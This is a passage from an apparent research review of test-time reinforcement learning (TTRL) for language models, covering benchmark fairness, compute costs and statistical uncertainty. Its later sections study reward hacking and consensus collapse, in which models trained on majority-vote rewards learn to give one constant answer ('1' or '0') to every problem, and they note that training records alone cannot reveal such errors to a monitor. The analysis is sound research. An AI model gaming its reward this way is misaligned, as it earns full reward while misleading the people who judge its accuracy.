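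The method made model rankings on related benchmarks agree more closely. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, and MathQA, where they are lettered options, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method was also less sensitive to its data than fine-tuning. Scores on MATH-500 varied by less than 1% depending on which labeled question was used, but by more than 16% depending on which of four datasets was used for fine-tuning. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because questions from one benchmark are more alike than four separate datasets are. With a small Qwen model on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary evaluation, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

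Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with models that other groups had made from it by further training in reasoning. In the published scores, these variants led the original by an average of 27.07 points. After every model had gone through the procedure, the gap nearly vanished, and the original beat several of the variants. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artifacts of familiarity with the task. The procedure doesn't remove every difference, however, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. That lead might be understated, because Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, whereas Zuo and colleagues allowed 32,768 for models with long reasoning.

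Some of the narrowing may be due to consistent prompts and settings instead of training, because the 27-point gap comes from scores published in different papers, while the later scores all come from one evaluation. For example, a variant of Llama-3.2-3B rose from a published 0.6 on MATH-500 to 40.5, while Oat-Zero-3B, a model trained further from it, fell from a published 50.0 to 46.3, which shrank the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8. But Zuo and colleagues had measured what appears to be the same Oat-Zero model at 41.9 before TTRL and 55.7 after it. Scoring every model in Wang and Heckel's setup before any training would separate the effect of training from that of the prompts and settings.

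They also tested models on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of hospital cases in which the model must choose among four diagnoses. The prompt contained the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results, imaging reports and a set of diagnostic criteria. No training set exists, and building one would require expert clinicians. Here the first step used four labeled cases, one for each diagnosis. The score of Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. The medical model MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two adapted Qwen3 models matched the accuracy an earlier paper reported for doctors. The scores of the adapted models are all transductive.

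The labeled cases mattered a great deal, because without them majority-vote training led Qwen2.5-1.5B to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, which gave it a score of 25%. On MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was already broadly familiar with the task, majority-vote training alone worked better than the labeled example alone, and combining the two worked best.

### Whether equal adaptation is fair

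Adapting a single model to the test questions makes its score hard to compare with anyone else's. Wang and Heckel's proposal turns this around, because if every model adapts in the same way, the comparison may become fairer. For two models $a$ and $b$, with transductive scores $T$ and inductive scores $I$,

$$T_a - T_b = (I_a - I_b) + \big[(T_a - I_a) - (T_b - I_b)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between their transductive gaps. If the gaps are equal, they cancel, and the comparison is sound even though both scores are too high. Wang and Heckel's test on held-out MATH-500 questions, covered in a later section, suggests that the gaps were small for the models they tried.

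Even with equal gaps, the procedure could erase a real difference. Many of the variants that Wang and Heckel compared got their gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics, which the procedure also gives the original model. Similarly, if a drug trial treated the placebo group just before measuring the outcome, both groups could do equally well even if the drug worked. The result does show that one labeled question and a few hundred updates can reproduce much of what larger training runs achieved, which is a serious criticism of those runs, but it doesn't show that the variants had gained only familiarity. Majority-vote training also sharpens a model's answers and may improve its reasoning, and someone who uses the original model unadapted gets none of these benefits.

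The same procedure also helps some models more than others. Fine-tuning on a shared dataset shows all the models the same correct answers, whereas a majority vote can only reward what a model already tends to produce, so it gives better labels to a model that starts with more relevant knowledge. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how much such knowledge matters by training models on eight mathematics problems, with true answers as labels. The training reward of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept climbing for about 300 steps, during which its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained only 10.8 points.

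Llama models also generalized poorly when the rewards came from the models themselves. Rahman and colleagues traced the difference to earlier training. After they gave a Llama base model more mathematical pretraining and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it generalized even with few examples, noisy labels or self-generated rewards.

It is reasonable for a benchmark to measure prior knowledge if that knowledge is mathematical skill, but less so if it consists of memorized test problems, and a majority vote can bring out either just as well. This problem is smaller when comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own descendants, which share its pretraining, than when comparing Qwen with Llama. A useful check would be to prepare models from several families both by fine-tuning on shared data and by majority vote, and see whether the two rankings agree on problems newer than all of the models.

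## Comparing adapted models with unadapted ones

Wang and Heckel's procedure prepares every model in the same way, but most published comparisons set one adapted model beside others that had no such preparation. A typical table, in an appendix by Zuo and colleagues, lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B after TTRL, with a score of 43.3 on AIME 2024, next to seven models of similar size that other groups had trained on between 1,400 and 3.1 million labeled examples. The table includes the amount of labeled data but doesn't show which model had trained on the test questions. Zuo and colleagues concede in a note that the different setup "makes the comparison seem unfair". They also describe TTRL as "surpassing all models trained on large-scale datasets", although one of the seven, Oat-Zero-7B, also scored 43.3.

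### What two scores must share

For a fair comparison, two models need the same access to the questions, the same computing budget, and comparable decoding rules, length limits and prompts. The models in the table differed in both access and computation. The adapted model had trained on all 30 problems 80 times, while the other models' developers had not deliberately trained them on any.

The decoding rules differ less, but they still matter. Most of the scores come from greedy decoding, so 43.3 means 13 problems out of 30. LIMR's score of 32.5 is an average over four random samples, so it doesn't match a whole number of problems. A single greedy run can also be misleading. When Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled from Oat-Zero-7B ten times, its average was 28.0, about 15 points below its score in the table. TTRL averaged 40.2 over 16 samples, so the adapted model had a lead that the greedy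 scores didn't show.

Giving every model the same length limit can be unfair too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes long chains of reasoning. With a limit of about 3,000 tokens, it scored 10.0 on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed it 32,768 tokens and measured 52.3, which is 12 points above the adapted model's average. The short limit favors models that write short responses. A careful comparison would report scores at a shared limit and at each model's own best limit.

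The same applies to prompts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without their usual chat template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. They recommend choosing the temperature and similar settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. *A Model Can Help Itself*, a paper on self-training, uses such a baseline, running the untuned model at the best temperature found in a sweep. Researchers should run this sweep on questions outside the test set, because choosing the temperature by test accuracy inflates the baseline.

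### What the computation could have bought

On AIME 2024, TTRL's adaptation and a single majority vote over 64 responses require

$$30 \times 80 \times 64 = 153{,}600 \quad\text{and}\quad 30 \times 64 = 1{,}920$$

responses. The ratio is 80, the number of passes, so it is 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500. These counts leave out the weight updates. TTRL trains on half of the responses, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the responses stay the same length, this raises the ratio on AIME from 80 to about 200.

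Anyone who reports the transductive score should count all the compute used for adaptation toward the 30 problems. That compute could instead be spread over later questions, since the adapted weights answer a new question with the usual amount of compute. In that case, accuracy on the later questions is what matters, so the inductive score is the one to report.

Ignoring the compute used for the updates, an unadapted model could use the same budget to vote over 5,120 responses per problem, but this would probably add little. In the results from He and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's voting accuracy on AMC was no better with 1,024 responses than with 32. Extra sampling alone therefore doesn't explain TTRL's advantage over voting. *Library of Hands* (2026) reports a similar control for planners that choose actions by searching with a learned model of their surroundings. With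 four times as many search iterations, the frozen planner used about four times as much compute per step, but it scored 2.6 points lower than it had with fewer iterations and stayed 36.1 points behind the adapted system.

The same compute could also be used to run a larger model. The compute needed for a response is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 5,120 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much as 512 from a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model also has to be better at mathematics. In TTRL's main results, unadapted Qwen2.5-32B scored 7.9 on AIME, below the unadapted 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

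The most informative alternative is to train on unlabeled questions from outside the benchmark. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards in separate runs on 12,000 problems from the MATH training set, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO set. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and the MATH and AIME runs matched the peak from training on true answers. If TTRL did better than such a model after the same number of updates, the difference would measure what access to the test questions had added.

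Equal budgets are easier to arrange between two adapted methods than between an adapted model and an unadapted one. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) compares its own method with TTRL using the same starting model (Qwen3.5-9B), unlabeled test questions and number of passes. TTRL improved on the starting model in some settings and fell below it in others. When comparing with an unadapted model, researchers can at least report how much extra computation and time adaptation takes. *ReTTT* (2026), which adapts an agent on simulated household tasks, lists the gradient steps per episode and the running time as a multiple of the unadapted model's.

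### Votes before and after adaptation

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the same model on the test sets themselves, again without answers. They compared maj@32, rather than pass@1, before and after adaptation, so both scores used the same decoding rule. They found "relatively limited, yet noticable" [sic] gains, which were larger on larger test sets.

By the end of this training, the model's answer to nearly every question no longer changed from sample to sample, so its pass@1 must have been close to its maj@32. Measured by pass@1, the run would have shown a much larger gain, but a user could have gotten most of that gain by majority voting with the original weights.

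The choice of metric similarly affects TTRL's results. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 rose by 36.7 points, but its maj@64 rose by 18.8, from 66.4 to 85.2. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was already correct for 37% of the problems when training began. The adapted model's average of 40.2 is about one problem better than that, whereas its pass@1 rose by 27 points. The comparison with 37% may understate TTRL's lead, because that figure was measured at the higher temperature used in training. Zuo and colleagues report that the adapted model's avg@64 beat the initial maj@64 by "a considerable margin" on every benchmark.

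The next table compares TTRL's 83.4 on MATH-500 with six static baselines. All six are Qwen2.5-Math-7B or models derived from it, and all the scores except the vote's are for single responses.

| Static baseline | Source of the score | Score | Adapted model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Zuo and colleagues | 46.7 | 36.7 |
| Starting model, better settings | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3 | 19.1 |
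| Starting model, majority vote of 64 | Zuo and colleagues | 66.4 | 17.0 |
| Majority-vote training on outside problems | Shao and colleagues | 76.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 82.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 94.1 | −10.7 |

The evaluation settings differ between rows, so a lead of a few points means little, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the baseline. For someone deciding whether to adapt the model or simply vote, the relevant result is the 17-point lead, which might shrink if the vote also used better settings. The comparison with outside training comes closest to estimating what the test questions contributed. Someone who just wants an accurate model of this size would do as well with the instruction-tuned version, and better with the distilled one if long responses are acceptable. Both needed large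 amounts of training data that TTRL doesn't need.

### Weak starting scores

The introduction of the TTRL paper reports a rise in AIME score from 12.9 to 40.2, an improvement of 211%. Zuo and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 slides report a rise from 16.7 to 43.3, an improvement of 159%. The paper's scores are averages over 16 samples, while those in the slides use greedy decoding, with a starting score taken from another group's paper. The absolute gains are almost the same, at 27.3 and 26.6 points, but a 3.8-point difference in the starting score, little more than one problem, changes the percentage improvement by 52 points.

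Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7 for the same starting model, averaged over ten runs. A score of 40.2 is 94% higher than that baseline. They allowed 4,096 tokens instead of 3,072, tuned the decoding settings, and used a more tolerant program to extract answers.

Chandak and colleagues made the same kind of check on *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers in their audit. *Spurious Rewards* reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from a starting score of 49.4. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting score as 64.3, which would reduce the gain to 6.5 points. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score as well. Chandak and colleagues could not settle this from published figures, and they ask researchers to release their trained weights and the individual responses behind each score.

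For some models trained on labeled problems, published figures show how much of the gain depends on evaluation settings. Zuo and colleagues list Oat-Zero-7B at 80.0 on MATH-500 and its starting model at 50.6, a gain of 29.4 points. In the common setup used by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the scores were 79.4 and 64.3. Better settings raised the starting model's score by almost 14 points but did not raise the trained model's, so the gain fell by about half. LIMR's score was also slightly lower in the common setup, at 76.5 instead of 78.0. If the same holds for TTRL, much of its 36.7-point gain on this benchmark would disappear against a well-configured baseline, but nobody appears to have rescored its adapted weights.

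The audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced statistically significant improvements in models that started from Qwen2.5-Math. Among the models trained further from the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. The same model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, so the starting and adapted models should run on the same machines.

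### How much thirty questions can show

Even with identical settings, a benchmark of 30 problems gives an imprecise estimate. At 40% accuracy with one answer per problem, the standard error is about 8.9 points, as in the earlier example of choosing among checkpoints, and a 95% interval runs from about 22% to 58%. This standard error measures how much the score would vary if the examiners drew another 30 problems from the same source. For accuracy on the actual 30 problems, the only uncertainty comes from randomly sampling the model's responses, and averaging 16 responses per problem reduces the standard error to at most 2.2 points.

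Averaging helps less with the wider population. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, with $n$ questions and $k$ responses to each. The squared standard error is then approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{nk}.$$

Averaging more responses per question shrinks only the second term. An adapted model's responses to a question tend to agree, so nearly all of the error in its score comes from the first term. The standard error therefore stays near 8.9 points however many responses researchers average.

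Given a new batch of problems, TTRL would adapt to them starting from the original weights. The 8.9 points therefore estimate the uncertainty in how well the whole procedure would do on another batch. The estimate is rough because training makes results on different questions depend on one another. It does not apply to the existing adapted weights on new problems, where accuracy could be lower by the whole transductive gap.

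A before-and-after comparison on the same problems needs a different standard error calculation. In the greedy results, the model went from 5 correct answers to 13, a gain of 26.7 percentage points. If adaptation corrected eight wrong answers and lost no correct ones, the standard error of that gain is 8.1 points. TTRL's improvement on AIME is too large to dismiss as luck in the choice of problems, but a gain of two or three problems could be luck.

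### An adapted model against GPT-4o

Comparisons between different models are more complicated. *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) applied a relative of TTRL to models that accept images, rewarding each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. According to the paper's abstract at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, the adapted InternVL-8B "surpasses GPT-4o by an average of 2.3% over 8 benchmarks" in image recognition. The adapted model averages 95.7, up from 66.7 before adaptation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averages 93.4.

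These tests are easier than the standard versions of the benchmarks. ImageNet, the best known of the eight, normally requires a choice among 1,000 categories, but here the prompt offered four options and asked for a single letter. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small, older open model, averaged 92.9 without adaptation and beat GPT-4o on five of the eight benchmarks, so a small model could match GPT-4o on this task without training at test time. InternVL's low scores before adaptation may reflect trouble with the format more than trouble recognizing images. One InternVL model scored 23.4 on satellite photographs, below the 25% expected from guessing, and fell to 13.3 after adaptation.

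Singh and colleagues write that they used only 20 unlabeled images per benchmark, but according to the appendix, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores come from adapting to 500. With 20 images, it averaged 78.7, almost 15 points below GPT-4o. The smaller InternVL3-2B did reach 95.0 with 20 images, so the claim holds for that model. Adapting to 500 images took 98 minutes, compared with about 25 seconds for ordinary inference.

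Training on the scored images is not the main problem here. The 500 images used for adaptation are about 1% of the ImageNet test images and 11% of the satellite photographs, so most of the scored images were new to the adapted model. Singh and colleagues also adapted another InternVL model to one variant of ImageNet and tested it on a second variant made up of artistic renditions. It scored 95.4 on the renditions, compared with 88.2 when adapted to them directly, so it had evidently learned something general about the task.

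The result shows that the adapted model gave more correct answers than GPT-4o on these eight four-option tests, but not that it is better at recognizing images in general or that it would have won if GPT-4o had received similar preparation. It also doesn't support the abstract's wider conclusion that such training can "match or exceed the strongest proprietary models", because GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and OpenAI had released stronger models before the paper appeared. On eight benchmarks of questions about images, the same adapted model did much worse than GPT-4o. Its individual scores average 57.5 and GPT-4o's average 75.0, although the paper prints these averages as 55.6 and 72.0.

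### Rules for reporting

Existing evaluation guidance largely omits this kind of training. The recommendations by Hochlehnert and colleagues cover random seeds, decoding settings, length limits, prompts, answer extraction and hardware, but not weight updates on the test questions. ARC Prize relies on hidden tasks instead of an explicit rule. A results table could address the most basic problem with two more columns, one for whether the model's weights changed after it received the test questions and one for how many responses it generated before scoring.

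## Consensus collapse and reward hacking

TTRL rewards agreement, so the training reward can keep rising while the model gets worse at mathematics. This has happened repeatedly in long runs on large sets of questions, and one model ended up answering "1" to every problem. On small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, accuracy usually doesn't drop, and researchers disagree about whether that makes training on test questions safe.

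### Reward hacking when the reward is agreement

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) takes its definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues. The proxy return is the average of the reward used in training, and the true return is the average of what the researcher wants. A proxy is hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Some papers also call it reward hacking when the true return only stalls.

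For TTRL with a large vote, let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model's final answer to question $x$ is $a$, and let $a^*_x$ be the true answer. Over $N$ questions,

$$J_{\text{proxy}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max_a \pi(a \mid x), \qquad J_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \pi(a^*_x \mid x).$$

When the majority answer to a question is correct, its share of the samples equals pass@1, so the two rise together. When the majority answer is wrong, increasing its share leaves less probability for the correct answer. This happened in the earlier sharpening example, where the wrong majority answer displaced the correct one, which is reward hacking on that question.

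A benchmark contains both kinds of question. Once agreement is complete, the proxy return is 1 and the true return equals the label accuracy. Complete agreement has therefore lowered average accuracy only if the final label accuracy is below the model's initial pass@1. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial label accuracy was well above its pass@1, so training it to always give its initial majority answers would have raised its average score. This would still have met the definition of reward hacking on every wrongly labeled question that the model had sometimes solved.

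Moya and colleagues work out when reward hacking occurs with a fixed verifier, a program that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses accepted and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Acceptance never falls in their idealized training, so accuracy declines whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p ,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%. A majority vote behaves differently from this verifier, because it changes with the model and rejects correct responses whenever the majority is wrong. The formula is therefore only an analogy for TTRL.

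Another of their results applies more directly to TTRL. They prove that the training record, including all prompts, responses and rewards, has the same distribution regardless of which accepted responses are correct, so no monitor can detect accepted errors from that record alone. TTRL's record doesn't depend on the true answers either, so detecting reward hacking requires either some labels or an outside assumption, such as that 30 competition problems don't all have the same answer.

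### What "collapse" can mean

Researchers use the word "collapse" for a fall in accuracy, but also for several changes in a model's output that can occur without one:

1. All responses to a question end in the same answer, while different questions still get different answers. The average share of the majority answer measures this.
2. The model gives one answer to every question. Counting the distinct answers across the benchmark reveals it.
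3. Entropy falls, so the model's next-token probabilities become less spread out.
4. The text degrades into nonsense or repetition, or becomes too short to contain any reasoning.

Consensus collapse, in which a model's samples converge because training rewards agreement, can mean agreement within each question or a single answer for every question. TTRL is designed to produce the first, which is harmless where the answer is right. The second is almost always a serious failure. Entropy and text quality can change independently of both. For example, a model might word its solutions in many different ways and always end with 12, or write the same fluent paragraph every time and be correct.

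He et al. define a model's collapse as the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. By that definition, a model that has settled on one answer per question has not collapsed if enough of those answers are right. Whether "collapse" means low reward accuracy or settling on one answer matters for the dispute about safety.

### Why a constant answer earns the maximum reward

If a model answers "1" to every question, every response matches the majority vote, so the average reward is 1, the maximum. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that giving the same response to every prompt is an optimal policy under this reward.

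A model that solved every problem would earn the maximum reward, but so would one that gave each problem its own fixed wrong answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ ways to assign one answer to each of 30 problems. All of them earn full reward, but only one is entirely correct.

The result of training depends on the starting model and on what is easiest to learn. A capable model's first votes are much better than chance, so early training often reinforces correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues expect the constant answer to take over when it is easier to learn than the mathematics. With thousands of varied problems, always answering 1 raises agreement on all of them, including those the model has not yet seen. Updates towards the same answer probably also point in a similar direction across questions, so they would add up as Wilson and colleagues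 described for correct reasoning.

Repeated voting lets a model earn rewards by giving the same answer to every question, because the labels change with the model's answers. In another run, Shafayat and colleagues took the starting model's majority answers once and kept them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable. With fixed labels, a model that answered 1 to everything would earn a reward only on questions labeled 1.

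In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent consensus collapse without freezing the labels. In one version, a vote on a rephrased question supplies the label for the original, and vice versa. In the other, a slowly updated copy of the model does the voting. They report more stable training with both. These changes make collapse harder to reach, but a model that answered 1 to everything would still earn full reward, because it would give the same answer to the rephrased question and the slow copy would eventually come to answer 1 as well.

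### The run on DAPO

The best-documented collapse occurred when Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 17,398 problems of DAPO. Each step used 16 problems with 32 responses to each, and the researchers tracked accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a run with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy the run with true answers eventually reached, and then fell steeply while that run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the voting reward, which served as a proxy for correctness, jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the starting model.

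At 16 problems a step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had finished one pass through the set, so overfitting to repeated questions can't explain the failure. The model had learned a habit that it also applied to problems it had never seen.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with some incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. One complete response consists of the word "espionage", a dash and the box. Shafayat and colleagues describe these tokens as essentially random, with very high entropy. The final answers were all the same, but the text before them had become less predictable, so anyone watching only for falling entropy would have missed the collapse.

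The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so an extra 0.3 of reward outweighs a total divergence of up to 300 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a response. A response of a few tokens is unlikely to diverge that much.

The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO while varying the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Combining the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

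Collapse also depends on how difficult the problems are. On 12,000 easier problems from the MATH training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed only after more than two passes. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model completed three passes without collapsing and scored about as well as when trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The result held whether they chose the easy problems by the starting model's accuracy or by the size of its majority votes, which requires no labels.

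### Correct reasoning and a boxed 0

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* warned in 2025 that a model could earn majority-vote rewards by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues published responses from a model that had learned to do this on science questions. They had trained Qwen2.5-3B with majority-vote rewards, and its scores improved before collapsing after about 500 steps.

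One response, from step 846, answers a question about how to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 grams of water. The model correctly multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams, but then puts 0 in the answer box. All the other responses to the question also gave 0 as the final answer, so this one earned the full reward of 1.0. In a second example, the model derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again puts 0 in the answer box.

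In these two examples, the text is readable and the reasoning is sound, unlike the random tokens in the DAPO run. The vote counts only the boxed answer, so the reward does not directly depend on the rest of the response, which may stay coherent or degrade. An accuracy near zero can therefore overstate how much ability a model has lost. In both examples the model could still solve the problem, and a scorer who read the working would have found the answer. Two published examples are too few to establish how often this holds across the whole benchmark, so it would be worth checking.

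### How rewards for confidence fail

Certainty-based rewards don't use a vote, so they fail in other ways. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tuned each method's settings separately. For a response of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, let $\pi_t$ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$, $H$ its entropy, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

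| Reward | Formula | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short responses |

The last two failures occur because the probability reward is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token response gets 0.00003. The model can therefore increase its reward about 13,000-fold by leaving out the reasoning and cutting its response from 100 tokens to 10.

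Averaging the log-probabilities removes this advantage, since both responses then score −0.105, but it favors repetition. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens to the longer response, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises to −0.011, and the response looks far more confident even though the padding contains no mathematics. He and colleagues suggest the average log-probability as a likely fix for the shortening, but it is the same quantity as the trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition in their experiments.

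Majority voting and self-certainty both declined gradually, and neither collapsed within the first pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute this to majority voting focusing on final answers, which avoids token-level distortions, and to self-certainty sharpening less aggressively.

Rahman and colleagues found self-certainty much less stable. It led to collapse in every setting they tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, it failed after about 200 steps, while majority voting did not. The separate tuning by He and colleagues might explain the difference. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang and colleagues also group self-certainty with the entropy rewards, as a measure that a model can maximize by repeating itself. This is possible because self-certainty is also an average over tokens.

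### Why small benchmarks look stable

To see how the number of questions affects collapse, He and colleagues drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems a step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. When the researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did.

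The stable runs repeated their questions far more often, so repetition doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. In 600 steps, the model went through a set of 32 problems 600 times and a set of 512 fewer than 38 times. He et al. suggest that training on a few questions causes "localized overfitting", in which the model's answers to those questions change but its general behavior changes little. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

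When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 itself, accuracy held and there was no sign of the constant answer. By the end, for nearly every question, the model gave the same response each time it was asked. They attribute this to the reward. With only 30 questions, the model's answers to each question soon agree completely, which leaves no differences in reward, so the weights stop changing. On a large set, the model keeps encountering new questions on which its answers differ, so the reward keeps pushing it toward more agreement.

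This account also fits the easy third of DAPO. Training on its roughly 5,800 problems should have collapsed if only size mattered. Instead, it stayed stable. The reward from voting quickly came close to 1 and settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from. In all the stable runs, the training signal may run out before the model finds the constant answer. This explanation remains a conjecture, as Shafayat and colleagues say.

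AIME 2024 and AMC, with 30 and 83 problems, are within the range of sizes where training stayed stable. MATH-500 is almost as large as the set on which training always collapsed. Zuo and colleagues got good results on it, but they trained for only ten passes, and its problems are easier than DAPO's. Their results therefore neither contradict the experiment nor show that a longer run would be safe.

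Consensus collapse can therefore go unnoticed on a small benchmark, because the score doesn't show that the model has already converged on one answer per question. Wrong answers that become permanent lower the average score only slightly, since the model rarely solved those questions before. By the rough estimates given earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, complete sharpening would add about 26 points on questions where the majority answer is correct and lose about 2 on the rest.

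### The dispute about safety

He et al. call test-time training "a safe and practical application" of these rewards. Besides the runs on small subsets, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a 40-problem version of AMC. The reward and the true accuracy both rose and then leveled off, and the model's score on AIME 2024 improved. In a run on all of DAPO with the same batch size, performance rose and then fell.

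Their most striking evidence is the run described earlier, in which training on 32 problems with confidently wrong majority answers still raised the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC. They argue that if training on almost nothing but wrong labels doesn't ruin a model, small-scale training is unlikely to do so under ordinary conditions.

The opposing view is that a stable score only means the errors are fixed in place. Shafayat and colleagues observed that nearly every AIME question ended with one repeated response, which supports this view, although they too regard test-time training as the more stable setting. The single-question runs by He and colleagues also support it, since training mostly didn't change whether an answer was correct.

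Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. He and colleagues ask whether training damages the model's general ability, and in their small runs it didn't. The critics ask whether the model's answers to the adapted questions are correct. In the run on 32 problems whose majority answer was wrong, the model improved on other problems, but its answers to the adapted questions became uniformly wrong. If those 32 problems had been a benchmark, the transductive score would have ended near zero. The run was safe for someone who planned to use the model on other problems but useless for someone who needed answers to these 32, which is the use a transductive score is supposed to measure.

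Localized overfitting is also an incomplete explanation. If training had changed only the model's answers to 32 problems, its scores on AIME and AMC should have stayed the same. Training must have changed something more general, perhaps the model's reasoning or perhaps only its familiarity with the answer format.

The evidence for safety is narrow, too. The experiments on subset size and wrong majorities used only mathematics problems and one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Other models are more fragile. In another experiment by He and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps on DAPO, so the largest safe set for such a model may be smaller. Training on test questions can also end in a constant answer, which is easy to find when there are few options. This happened when Wang and Heckel adapted a small Qwen model, without labeled examples, to hospital cases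 with four possible diagnoses.

The results support a weaker claim than He and colleagues make. A few hundred updates on a few dozen mathematics problems are unlikely to severely damage a Qwen model's general ability. The correctness of the answers it settles on depends on its initial votes and on how much it learns from the other questions.

### Results outside mathematics

Majority voting has worked less well on other subjects. Rahman and colleagues trained models with it on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialized for mathematics, improved without later collapsing. That model also did well on science questions, so the outcome probably depends on how much relevant knowledge a model starts with.

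In October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* reported the results of using TTRL to adapt Qwen3.5-9B to four tests of social understanding. The questions in IntentQA are about why a person in a video did something, those in MOSEI are about a speaker's sentiment, and those in UR-FUNNY are about whether a clip contains a joke. In PrefEval, the user reveals a preference during a long conversation and then makes a request, and the model has to write a helpful reply that respects the preference. The table gives scores before and after adaptation with 4 or 16 responses per question.

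| Test | Before | TTRL, 4 responses | TTRL, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA | 55.25 | 56.00 | 53.84 |
| MOSEI | 64.86 | 63.47 | 68.81 |
| UR-FUNNY | 63.11 | 65.81 | 60.13 |
| PrefEval | 44.72 | 36.52 | 18.26 |

The changes on UR-FUNNY are small for a test of 224 clips. The fall on PrefEval took only three passes and is far too large to be luck, since the test has 597 questions and the standard error of the starting score is about 2 points. The researchers trained separately on each of PrefEval's three 199-question tasks, so the adaptation sets were small compared with those in the DAPO experiments.

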